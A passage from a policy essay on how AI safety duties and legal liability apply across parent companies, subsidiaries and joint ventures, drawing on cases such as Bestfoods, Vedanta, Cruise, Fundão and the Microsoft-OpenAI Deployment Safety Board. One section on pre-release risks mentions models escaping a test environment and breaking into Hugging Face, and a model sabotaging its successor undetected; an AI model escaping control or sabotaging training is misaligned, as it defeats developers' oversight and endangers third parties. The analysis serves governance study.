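The Code addresses its commitments to "Signatories", so a signature most naturally binds the company that gave it. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for the Code, which fits this reading. It is less clear whether a parent could sign on behalf of a subsidiary that trains its own models. If the subsidiary is a provider, it has the Act's duties whether or not anyone signs. A regulator or customer who sees a famous brand on the list of signatories should check which company signed.

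### China and South Korea

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that use generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. T's model would be outside these rules even if P's whole business depended on it, because the exclusion doesn't depend on how essential the internal use is. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity, could still apply.

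South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts national defence and security but has no general exemption for research. It requires AI businesses to identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle of systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. A company that kept a model like T's entirely to itself would probably not have to comply, even if the model passed that threshold, because the Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI and *provides* it. A law's definition of who must comply can therefore exempt in-house research almost as well as an explicit exclusion.

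### Why research gets an exemption

These laws exempt research because an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory should not need a regulator's attention. Researchers train many models that fail, and often can't describe a model's risks until they have tested it. Rules meant for products could be especially burdensome for universities. The Commission took account of this when it settled on 10²³ operations, setting aside several smaller models because academic and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. Product standards would also make little sense for a model trained to deceive people so that researchers could study deception.

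This reasoning assumes that the experiment stays in the laboratory. The EU's chemicals regulation makes that a condition by requiring scientific research to take place under controlled conditions. The AI Act's exclusions depend mainly on a model's purpose and whether it has reached the market, but a research model with no customers can still have internet access.

Some of the worst outcomes can happen before a model is released. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. An employee, or a model that helps train its successor, could sabotage the next model in a way that later tests miss. A model could also escape its developer's control during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the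 AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The period before release can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. If a model is headed for the EU market, the life-cycle duties cover that period. The objection is much stronger for a model that the company intends to keep in-house.

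Supporters of the exemption can reply that AI companies already have good reason to prevent theft and sabotage, and that hacking is a crime whether a person or an AI does it. But a company may spend too little on preventing harm that would mostly fall on others, and criminal law usually applies after the damage is done. The case for an exemption is strong when a university trains a small model on an isolated computer, but weak for a run as large as T's, especially if the model will soon have access to P's systems.

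Removing the exemption would not be enough, because the AI Office would still have to find out that such a model existed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected violations. If a model has no customers, the AI Office may first learn of it from one of these people.

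## When a separate subsidiary does the risky work

P's revenue can make its subsidiary S a large developer under American law, but owning S doesn't by itself make P liable for harm that S's model causes. The law normally gives a parent company the same limited liability as any other shareholder. If the subsidiary can't pay its debts, the parent loses what it invested, but creditors can't pursue it for more.

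Suppose S was worth $100 million and its model caused $10 billion of damage. The victims could take everything S had, which would make P's shares in S worthless, but they would bear the other $9.9 billion themselves.

Limited liability lets people invest in many businesses without watching each one or risking their homes. This justification is weaker for P, which can easily watch S. Accident victims, unlike a bank that lends to S, also never chose to deal with a company that might be unable to pay. Bradshaw (2020) argues in *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad* that the problem is especially bad in corporate groups, because the parent collects the profits of a risky business but usually avoids its liabilities.

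A court can still hold a parent company liable if the court disregards the subsidiary's separate legal status, finds that the parent ran the dangerous operation itself, or finds that the parent owed the victims a duty of care and was careless.

### Disregarding the separate company

When a court "pierces the corporate veil", it ignores the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary and holds the parent liable for the subsidiary's acts. American courts do this when someone has misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose, most notably fraud. English courts do it even more rarely. A standard example is a man who moved his property into a new company to avoid selling it.

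A court won't pierce the corporate veil and hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's actions just because the parent owns all of the subsidiary or shares some of its directors. If the parent set up the subsidiary to hire researchers abroad, funded it properly and kept separate accounts, an attempt to pierce the veil would very probably fail, however dangerous the subsidiary's model was.

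### Running the dangerous operation

A parent company can also be liable for its own actions. The leading American case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced on FindLaw), concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that had polluted the soil and groundwater since the late 1950s. In 1965 the food company CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, created a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the plant's business, and the pollution continued. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste on the site. The federal government planned a clean-up costing tens of millions of dollars and sued to recover the money.

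The federal law on hazardous waste makes anyone who "operates" a polluting facility pay for cleaning it up. The trial judge held the parent company, CPC, liable because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and put its own people in senior jobs there. An appeals court reversed that decision by seven votes to six.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial judge should have asked whether CPC had operated the plant, and that control over the company that owned the plant did not prove that it had. To count as an operator, CPC would have had to manage or direct work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

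Under the Court's ruling, a parent can supervise a subsidiary in ordinary ways, such as monitoring its performance, overseeing its budget and setting general policies, without becoming an operator. People with jobs at both companies can "change hats", and courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. That presumption weakens if they do something plainly bad for the subsidiary but good for the parent.

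G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, held no position at the subsidiary, yet the trial judge found that he had issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might go beyond normal oversight and sent the case back to have his role examined more closely.

The hazardous-waste law doesn't cover AI models, so *Bestfoods* is only an analogy. If an AI law used the same test, P could safely approve S's budget, ask for test results and publish a safety policy for the whole group. P would run a greater risk of liability if its head of safety, who had no job at S, decided which tests S ran and what S told regulators. Giving that person a formal position at S would reduce the risk, even if the work stayed the same.

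### Taking on a duty of care

English courts can hold a parent liable in negligence if it took on enough responsibility for the subsidiary's dangerous work. In *Vedanta Resources plc v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers said a copper mine had spent 15 years discharging toxic waste into their only source of water. A Zambian subsidiary of Vedanta, a British company, owned the mine. Vedanta itself employed 19 people, eight of them directors, in a group with 82,000 workers.

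The villagers sued both companies in England. To keep the case there, they had to show an arguable claim against Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court said ordinary negligence law applied, with no special test for parent companies. Whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty of care depended on how far, and in what way, it had taken over, controlled, supervised or advised on the running of the mine.

Some of the best evidence came from Vedanta's own publications. Bradshaw explains that the Court relied on a report called *Embedding Sustainability*, which stressed that Vedanta's board oversaw the subsidiaries. Vedanta had set environmental standards for the group and described the training, monitoring and enforcement behind them. The Court found the claim arguable and let it proceed. The companies settled in 2021, so no judge decided whether Vedanta had owed the villagers a duty.

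Two years later, the UK Supreme Court applied the same approach to oil spills in the Niger Delta in *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021). The claimants were a farming and fishing community of about 40,000 people and 2,335 residents of another area. Shell's Nigerian subsidiary operated the pipelines for a joint venture in which it held 30% and Nigeria's state oil company held 55%.

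Shell set mandatory safety and environmental standards for all its companies. It organised its business into lines that cut across legal entities, and staff in a business line generally had to approve a decision before the subsidiary formally took it. If a spill of more than 1,000 litres reached a sensitive area, a member of the parent's executive committee had to be told within 24 hours. Shell argued that the subsidiary made all the relevant operational decisions and that the parent had little oversight of its daily work.

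Two lower courts had thrown out the claim against the parent. The Supreme Court reversed them because they had weighed disputed evidence before the claimants could see Shell's internal documents or question its witnesses. It held only that there was a real issue to try. The litigation continued after a June 2025 judgment on points of Nigerian law, according to *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta*, a guide for companies by the law firm Ashurst.

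The UK Supreme Court also distinguished controlling a company from managing its work. Every parent can control its subsidiary in some sense, but whether it owes a duty depends on what it does with that power. A parent can owe a duty if its group-wide policies contain errors that a subsidiary follows, or if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary, even if it never does so. The Court repeated these two points from *Vedanta* without deciding whether they applied to Shell.

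An AI company's published safety framework could become evidence of this kind. Suppose P promised to enforce its framework at every company it controls, then never checked S. If S's model harmed people, their families could argue that P had publicly taken on a responsibility and abandoned it. They would still have to prove that P's carelessness caused the harm, which could be difficult if a criminal had misused the model. Bradshaw describes a 2018 case in which workers and visitors on a Kenyan tea plantation sued Unilever, the parent of the plantation's owner, over attacks by third parties after an election. The claim failed at an early stage, largely because the connection between Unilever and the victims was too weak.

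### Whether it pays to supervise

A parent that supervises its subsidiary closely may prevent accidents, but the supervision also gives the victims of any accident a better case against the parent. Some made-up numbers show how strong the incentive not to supervise could be. Suppose S has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and supervision by P would cut the chance to 0.5%. S is worth $100 million, which P loses in any accident. The table leaves out the cost of supervision.

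| Liability rule | P's expected loss without supervision | P's expected loss with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| P is never liable | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| P is liable only if it supervised | $2 million | $50 million |
| P is always liable | $200 million | $50 million |

Supervision cuts the expected damage from $200 million to $50 million under all three rules. P has a small financial reason to supervise if it is never liable and a large one if it is always liable, but the middle rule gives it a reason not to supervise.

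The middle row overstates the effect of *Vedanta*, because a parent with a duty of care pays only if it was careless and its carelessness caused the harm. But even if P had to pay after only one accident in ten, its expected loss with supervision would be about $5.5 million, more than the $2 million it would lose by doing nothing.

Under the American case *Bestfoods*, P could do a good deal of monitoring before it risked becoming an operator. English judges, however, may count similar monitoring as evidence against a parent, even if it is what a conscientious parent would do. In November 2025 the High Court in London held the mining company BHP liable under Brazilian law for the collapse of a dam belonging to a company it half owned. Ashurst notes that the judge's evidence of BHP's control included audits and spreadsheets of deadlines on matters such as costs, risk and critical incidents.

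Bradshaw warned in 2020 that parent companies might respond to *Vedanta* by pulling back from group-wide supervision, or at least from describing it in public. Ashurst later advised parents to choose deliberately between limiting their daily involvement, to reduce the risk of liability, and supervising more closely, to prevent negligence. It also advised them not to claim more control in public than they have. This advice is better evidence of the trade-off than Bradshaw's prediction, but it doesn't show that parents have pulled back.

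An AI company's easiest precaution might be to reword its framework. P's lawyers could define "we" as P alone, while P's safety staff kept helping S informally. P would then have made no public promise about S for outsiders to hold it to. Extending the framework to every subsidiary would close that gap, but the added wording could also help someone suing P.

### Requiring supervision by law

Lawmakers don't have to leave this choice to the parent. They can require it to supervise its subsidiaries regardless of the liability rules, and punish it if it doesn't. Bradshaw prefers this solution. She would require management systems and other forms of due diligence by statute and have a well-funded public agency enforce these requirements, so that poor villagers wouldn't have to enforce them in court.

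This is a good reply to the incentive problem, but the penalty has to be large enough. In the middle row of the table, P saves $48 million by not supervising S. If the agency caught half the parents that failed to supervise, the fine would have to exceed $96 million to cancel that saving. New York can seek at most $1 million for a first violation of its frontier AI law. An agency could instead stop S from training or releasing models until P had a working system, which might cost P far more than a fine.

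Neither the state frontier AI laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require a parent to supervise a subsidiary's ordinary work, so for now a parent like P can mostly decide for itself whether to do so.

An agency would also have to distinguish real supervision from paperwork. Vedanta had a certified environmental management system, but the villagers still complained of 15 years of pollution. Bradshaw cites evidence that such systems can reduce environmental harm when companies take them seriously. An inspector would therefore need to see both the policy requiring a test at S and what P did after a bad result.

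### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did the risky work of running driverless taxis. It was founded in San Francisco in 2013, and GM bought a majority of it in March 2016. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, became chair of Cruise's board two years later, according to Fortune (2024). By the time of the accident, GM owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company.

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was critically injured.

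Exponent, an engineering firm, later found that an error in the car's map had contributed to this second movement. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

The Nissan's driver fled. Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and Cruise's leaders spent much of the night trying to correct them with a short video that ended before the dragging. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a statement that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong.

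By then, a contractor at the scene had seen a trail of blood leading to the car. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director told colleagues in the emergency chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A 45-second video showing the dragging had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, when it finished processing the rest of the car's data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day.

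### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video for officials without explaining what it showed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission. The firm found that internet problems had probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly. Nobody from Cruise told those officials about the dragging.

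One of those meetings was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon, which had to describe what happened after the crash, and out of a second report ten days after the accident.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel couldn't determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the department. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers.

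Cruise's employees said that they had shown the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with them. Their account suggests that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging from every public body, but it doesn't excuse the written reports to NHTSA.

### The findings and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also found that Cruise had misunderstood its duty to be open with the government. At least one employee said that Cruise had a written emergency plan but abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work, and other facts the firm found seemed to support this.

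The law firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, but it hadn't interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission is stronger evidence about the written reports than the firm's view ten months earlier.

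Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it to prosecutors every year for three years. In return, prosecutors put the criminal case on hold. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). CarPro reported that Cruise also had to give NHTSA a plan for complying better with the reporting rules.

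The business consequences were much larger. Cruise replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and GM scaled back its plans for self-driving cars, as Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after putting more than $10 billion into it, and decided to fold Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. A parent can therefore lose a great deal when a subsidiary fails, even if no court makes it pay the subsidiary's debts. GM had more to lose than P does in the table, where S is worth only $100 million, so it had a stronger reason to supervise its subsidiary.

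### How far GM's oversight reached

GM had considerable power over Cruise through its shares and its place on the board, but below board level Cruise seems to have run itself. Quinn Emanuel concluded in a footnote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". In its annual report for 2022, GM told investors that safety would govern how fast Cruise expanded, but it pointed to Cruise's own safety management system. In Vedanta's terms, GM vouched for Cruise's safety but did not quite claim to supervise it.

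All the senior people Quinn Emanuel lists in that night's emergency chat worked for Cruise. Employees recalled that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, insisted on personally approving any video or statement for the media. Quinn Emanuel's review excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and the company's wider safety processes, so its findings don't show whether GM's engineers ever reviewed the software or the emergency plan.

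GM's involvement is easier to see after the accident. GM was one of Quinn Emanuel's clients, and the firm briefed GM's board during the investigation. By January 2024, Craig Glidden, formerly GM's top lawyer, was Cruise's president. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that GM blamed poor leadership at Cruise. That explanation matches the law firm's findings, but it also suited GM, which had held the power to change that leadership for seven years.

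Board oversight would probably have been too slow to fix the reports. Cruise sent NHTSA its first written report less than a day after the collision. To change that report, GM would have needed a rule already in place, such as one requiring its own safety lawyers to approve anything Cruise told a regulator about a serious injury. A rule like Shell's, which requires that an executive hear about a large spill within 24 hours, would have got the news to GM, but perhaps not before Cruise filed its report.

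None of this proves that the failure happened because Cruise was a separate company. Federal reporting rules applied to Cruise directly, so there was no gap in the law's scope, and Cruise's own lawyers and government-affairs staff had the information they needed. Uber's self-driving group had serious safety failings too, and it was part of Uber itself when one of its cars killed a pedestrian. A reviewer from GM might have been calmer than people at Cruise who felt besieged by the press, and might have added the missing sentence about the dragging. But in 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges that included hiding a deadly ignition-switch defect from NHTSA.

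## Joint ventures, partnerships and spinouts

GM owned about 79% of Cruise, so it could clearly overrule Cruise's managers. A joint venture may have no owner with that power. In the fictional venture J, which P and an outside company own equally, it can easily happen that neither owner takes responsibility for a safety decision.

The owners of a venture usually agree on a list of decisions that both must approve. A typical list includes the annual budget, new shares, large loans, the choice of chief executive and a sale of the business. These approval rights protect the owners' money. Unless the owners add model safety to the list, J's managers decide when a model is ready. J may have no safety staff or framework of its own, and each owner may assume that the other is running the tests.

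Even owners who understand the risk may leave the work to each other. Suppose a thorough test of J's model costs $10 million and would cut each of the two owners' expected losses by $8 million. Neither will pay for the whole test alone, because it would spend $10 million to save itself $8 million. If they split the bill, each spends $5 million to save $8 million, but one of them has to propose the split and get the other to agree.

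The wording of an approval right can also decide who wins a disagreement. If J needs both owners' consent to start a training run and also to stop one, either owner can prevent a run from starting, but an owner who becomes worried partway through cannot stop it unless the other agrees.

Approval rights can block a safety measure. OpenAI said in its charter that it would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building highly capable AI safely, and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this commitment his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew, Amodei wrote in his notes that he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival.

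### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to assign safety decisions jointly. They have never merged their AI work into one company, but Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products, so each controls part of what reaches the public. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed the board's review before its first release or "downstream deployment", meaning its use in another product. Staff from both companies documented the model's risks and the tests they had run. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

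In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

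Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. The NZ Herald's reprint of the article quotes him as saying that the Indian tests used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed.

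Microsoft later changed its account. It has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which makes the use of the model fairly certain. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that the test bypassed the board and that OpenAI had advised against it. The evidence that Microsoft skipped the review is good but comes from former insiders and journalists, since neither company has published the board's records.

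In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was called Sydney and was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have noticed the same odd personality months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. That may be true of the first tests, but Microsoft's statement did not indicate that a later one had used GPT-4. The known harm was a rude and erratic chatbot, but the same sequence of events could have been much worse with a more dangerous model.

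The board seems to have had authority on paper but little practical power. Once OpenAI had handed over the model, Microsoft had the servers, the product and the users, and could start a test without asking. OpenAI objected again before the public launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, but Microsoft could ignore its warnings. The board's wording may also have left room for argument, because a company can describe a small trial as research and say the first release comes later.

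OpenAI's directors were no better informed. The chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the Indian test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

Little has come out about the Deployment Safety Board's work since 2023. In 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers didn't think GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, needed the board's review. The company's top lawyer, she reported, had said otherwise. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofits to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required, Piedmont Exedra reported. The expert replied that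 a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical, so his testimony isn't evidence that Altman did either.

Microsoft needs the joint board less because it now trains more models of its own. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 internal reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. It also describes the release of MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model, first to selected customers and then to the public in August. Microsoft can carry out these reviews without a partner's consent, but they don't determine who makes the final decision when a Microsoft product uses an OpenAI model.

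### The Fundão dam

Mining provides a much deadlier example of shared control. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam, near the Brazilian town of Mariana, collapsed and released tens of millions of cubic metres of mining waste. The mud buried the village of Bento Rodrigues and flowed more than 600 kilometres down the Doce river to the Atlantic. The collapse killed 19 people, 14 of them workers at the dam.

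The Brazilian mining company Vale and a subsidiary of the Anglo-Australian mining group BHP each owned half of Samarco, the company that ran the mine and the dam. They appointed equal numbers of directors, and neither could outvote the other. Samarco had its own managers and engineers, and BHP classed it as a venture that BHP did not operate. Vale also sent waste from one of its own mines to the dam.

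The engineers the three companies hired to explain the collapse traced it to a series of repairs and changes. The dam was supposed to stand on well-drained sand. Its original drains failed in 2009, and the replacement design let more water build up. Samarco then found that a concrete drainage tunnel under one side was too weak to carry a higher dam. In 2012 it moved that part of the wall back, onto ground that contained soft mud, and kept raising it. As the load grew, the mud squeezed outwards and loosened the wet sand above, which suddenly flowed like a liquid.

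About 620,000 people, businesses, towns and other claimants sued BHP in London. BHP argued that Samarco was an independent company that made its own operational decisions. In November 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell found BHP liable on two grounds, both under Brazilian law. One was Brazil's environmental statute, which makes a "polluter" liable without proof of fault and defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the activity that caused the damage. The judge held that BHP met this definition because BHP and Vale together controlled Samarco through their shareholders' agreement and their directors, and because BHP had taken part in assessing and managing the risks of Samarco's operations.

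She also found BHP at fault. Repeated seepage and cracking had made the danger foreseeable, and it was negligent to keep raising the dam without a proper stability analysis, which would have shown that the work had to stop.

J's lawyers could argue that an owner with half the votes doesn't control the company, and some readings of American AI laws would support them. O'Farrell's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, since two owners who can run a company only by agreeing are both running it. Her decision applies Brazilian environmental law to particular facts, so it doesn't bind a court interpreting "control" in a Californian statute. It is still a detailed example of a judge examining how a half-owned company worked and finding that joint control was enough.

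BHP said it would appeal, but the High Court refused it permission in January 2026, which left BHP to ask the Court of Appeal. The judgment covers only liability, and damages will be decided later. BHP and Vale had already agreed in 2024 to split equally whatever the English courts awarded, though before the disaster no one had settled as clearly who should stop the dam from being raised.

### Buying the team without the company

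A large company can get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it, by licensing the technology, hiring the leading staff and leaving the developer in place under a new chief executive.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and most of its roughly 70 employees. The founders were Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Google made a similar deal that August with Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and hired about 30 people, including the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google until 2021.

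Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business, and then cleared it. Safety commitments have no equivalent rule for when a team moves to another company. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft, Inflection was one of 16 companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit to publish a safety framework. METR found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and Inflection isn't among them. The lapse probably did little harm, since Inflection had given up competing at the frontier, but the promise was made by a company that had already lost the people it mattered to.

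Weights, staff, know-how and compute can each go to a different place in such a deal, or when a spinout leaves its parent.

Model weights are the easiest to follow, because they are a file and a contract can limit what the recipient does with it. Without such a term, few duties go with them. *More on SB 53*, an essay written while California's law was still a bill, pointed out that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing and customising someone else's model. It also asked who must update the public report on a model when an outsider changes it substantially. Under the final law, the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the changed version, so the original developer probably has no reporting duty for a version that someone else releases. Under European law, a provider's duties can stay with the original developer,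 and emergency orders under the federal FRONTIER Act would apply to every copy of a suspended model.

A licence also creates a second copy of the model's weights. After Inflection's deal with Microsoft, Inflection's security measures could protect only its own copy, and a thief could try to steal Microsoft's. If the original developer later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it needs to know who else holds the weights and have some right to make them act.

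Staff who change employers leave the old employer's framework behind and come under the new employer's, if it has one, but they keep their duties of confidentiality to the old employer. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $1.7 million at stake. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would drop the clause and that it had never taken back anyone's shares. In an open letter in June 2024, Kokotajlo and others complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. A researcher who moved from P to X might know that P's model had failed a test but be unable to tell X's customers.

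Know-how is harder to trace because much of it is in people's heads, such as which training methods work, which waste months, and which safety tests a model can fool. None of the frontier AI laws imposes duties based on it. It can also make a compute threshold less effective, because a team that already knows which methods fail can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Taking know-how to a new company can help or harm safety. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2023 their new company published the first safety framework of this kind.

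Compute leaves the best records, such as contracts, bills and electricity use, but supplying it creates few duties. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's training runs on its own supercomputers without becoming the developer of the models. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough capacity to train a powerful model, but the law that passed a year later does not. If P kept renting chips to X after the split, P could see how much X was using but might have no duty to ask why.

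A lawsuit against Character.AI tested whether a larger company with these connections could also be held responsible. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. She argued that the technology had begun at Google and that Google had supported Character.AI with money, staff and computing services. Google replied that the two were separate companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the claims that Google had helped to make a component of a defective product and had knowingly assisted in the harm. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

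The boy died in February 2024, six months before the licence deal, so the deal played no part in his death. The judge accepted only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable. Even so, Garcia's argument reached further than any of the frontier AI laws would, because it depended on what Google had contributed and didn't require Google to own Character.AI or to have trained its model.

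### AI ventures now in business

Most of the large AI joint ventures in the news build data centres. Several others adapt or deploy models.

| Venture | Owners | What it does with models |
|---|---|---|
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI and SoftBank, half each | Adapts OpenAI's business products for Japanese companies and sells them |
| Reliance Enterprise Intelligence | Reliance 70%, Meta 30% | Builds business tools in India on Meta's Llama models |
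| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI has the majority, investment firms the rest | Sends engineers to fit OpenAI's models into clients' operations |
| TikTok USDS Joint Venture | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX 15% each, ByteDance 19.9%, other investors the rest | Retrains TikTok's recommendation system on American users' data |

None of the four is known to train a frontier model from scratch, so J has no close counterpart among them. The first three mostly rely on a model that one owner has already trained and, presumably, tested under its own framework. The open questions are about later changes. For example, an engineer might connect the model to a bank's payment system, or fine-tune it on a client's data in a way that weakens its refusals. The developer didn't test that version, and the client may not know that it needs testing.

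The partner is often a company with no experience of frontier safety. METR lists twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, and neither SoftBank nor Reliance is among them. At SB OAI Japan, SoftBank would probably leave model safety to OpenAI. That is reasonable for the underlying model, but less so for a version customized for a Japanese client, because SoftBank's staff may know the client much better. The owners may have assigned responsibility for safety in their contract, which isn't public.

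Reliance Enterprise Intelligence differs because Meta has released the weights of many Llama models for anyone to download. The venture could keep using such a model even if Meta sold its 30% stake and wanted the venture to stop. Meta can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers, so its influence would have to come from its licence terms or its rights as a shareholder.

TikTok's American venture, which began work in January 2026, is far from frontier AI, but it divides duties between companies unusually explicitly. American law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app in the United States. Under the deal, the venture is responsible for data protection, the security of the algorithm and content moderation, while other TikTok companies keep advertising and online shopping. Outsiders can dispute whether ByteDance's 19.9% stake, almost the same size as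 P's in X, still gives it too much influence, but they know which company is supposed to answer for the retrained system. The owners wrote this down because a government was forcing the sale and national security officials were watching. In an ordinary commercial venture, nobody requires the owners to do so.

### OpenAI's promises about the companies it controls

When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it made one of the few public safety commitments that mention controlled companies. A public benefit corporation may weigh a public purpose against profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's directors. Microsoft got about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments from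 OpenAI.

Several of these concern the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described its role as overseeing major model releases. Under the commitments, it remains a committee of the Foundation, with authority to oversee the safety and security practices of OpenAI and the affiliates it controls in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's policy. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

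This reaches further than the Frontier Governance Framework, which names two OpenAI companies and has no rule for the rest. If OpenAI moved a research team into a new subsidiary, the committee could still oversee it. The OpenAI Deployment Company should be covered too, since OpenAI has said it controls that company. Coverage of SB OAI Japan is less certain because OpenAI owns only half of it. The committee could keep a new model from reaching the Japanese venture by stopping OpenAI from releasing it, but its authority over what the venture did with a released model would depend on whether half ownership counts as control.

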